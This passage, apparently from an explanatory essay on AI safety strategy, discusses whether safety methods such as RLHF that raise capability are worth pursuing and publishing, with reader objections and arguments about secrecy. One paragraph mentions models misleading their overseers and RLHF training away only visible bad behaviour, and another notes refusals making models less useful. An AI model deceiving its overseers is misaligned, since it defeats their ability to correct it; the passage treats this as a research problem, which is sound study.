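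The survey shows that few in this group favour a strict ban. It is poor evidence for the stronger position, because a person can oppose a strict ban without wanting anyone to seek out such methods. It also can't show that good methods of this kind exist.

The main argument is that companies stand to make enormous sums from more capable AI and will keep building it, so they have a commercial reason to adopt safety methods that improve performance. They would adopt methods that reduce performance only out of goodwill. RLHF is the chief example of a safety method that improved performance. All the leading companies, including some that show little concern about extinction, adopted it because their products would have been worse without it. The ideal method would remove the risk of extinction and raise capability so much that no serious competitor could do without it. Supporters of this approach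 admit that no such method exists yet, and they warn against presenting ordinary capability gains as safety work.

In a 2022 Anthropic study, training models to be helpful and harmless improved the capabilities of large models but reduced those of models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters. This suggests that some alignment taxes may disappear as models grow, and that experiments on small models could lead researchers to abandon a method too early.

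One of several objections from readers was that RLHF only seems to have a negative alignment tax because it combines two goals, helpfulness and harmlessness. A company could instead tell its raters to reward helpfulness and ignore harm. The resulting model would refuse fewer requests, and users who dislike refusals might find it more capable than a model also trained to be harmless. The reply was that RLHF does far more to a raw language model than add refusals. That is true, but the refusals still make the model less useful to those users.

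Another objection was that even if a safety method raises performance, a company may know a cheaper way to get the same improvement, in which case choosing the safety method still costs extra. This applies to step labels wherever an answer key makes final-answer rewards almost free.

The most serious objection was that a method can improve today's models without making safe AI easier to build relative to dangerous AI. Suppose a dangerous transformative system is ten years of work away and a safe one is fifteen. A method that saves three years on both leaves them seven and twelve years away. Its alignment tax is negative by the usual measure, but the five-year gap remains and the dangerous system arrives sooner. To help, the method would have to save more time on the safe system than on the dangerous one. The post's authors agreed and said they valued only methods that push development towards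 safe systems.

### The case for holding such methods back

Publishing a method that makes AI more useful may bring in more investment. Hilton acknowledged that this applies to truthful models, which are commercially valuable. He thought the harm would probably be small, but still recommended special caution about what to publish and deploy. The critic of RLHF went further, arguing that the method removed an obstacle to selling language models and that safety researchers should have foreseen this.

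The incentive argument makes this problem worse, because whatever leads a profit-seeking company to adopt a safety method also makes the method a contribution to capabilities. A method with a positive tax is less dangerous to publish. For example, training a model to write solutions that a small verifier can check is unlikely to speed up AI much if the model loses a good part of its accuracy.

Adopters can also take the part of a method that improves capability and leave out the part that improves safety. Researchers kept step labels but dropped the human endorsement, and companies kept splitting tasks but no longer kept the subtasks small and checkable. In such cases the capability gain spreads more widely than the safety gain, so a method is a much better candidate for publication if its safety benefit is hard to remove.

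Another worry is that RLHF hides problems by training away only the bad behaviour that people can see. Christiano thought this downside was small, since researchers can still train models without RLHF, or with a deliberately weak supervisor whose mistakes a stronger one can detect. These experiments produce realistic examples of models misleading their overseers, which researchers need in order to study the problem.

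Christiano also doubted that holding back would gain much time. If developers avoid making models more useful, Christiano argued, people will underestimate what the models can do, investment will grow later and faster, and the change will be more abrupt. Christiano expected most useful safety work to happen once researchers had systems close to the dangerous level, so slowing progress early is worth less than slowing it near the end. This is a reasonable argument against delay in 2017 or 2020, but it becomes an argument for delay as systems approach that level.

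Secrecy has not held other developers back for long. OpenAI withheld o1's training method, and about four months later DeepSeek published a recipe for a model with similar reasoning ability. If safety teams had kept the four oversight methods secret, they would probably have delayed retrieval hardly at all and step labels by a year or two at most. They would also have prevented other safety researchers from testing the methods and finding their faults. Similarly, because outsiders don't know how OpenAI rewarded o1, they can't tell whether its readable reasoning came from careful training or from luck.
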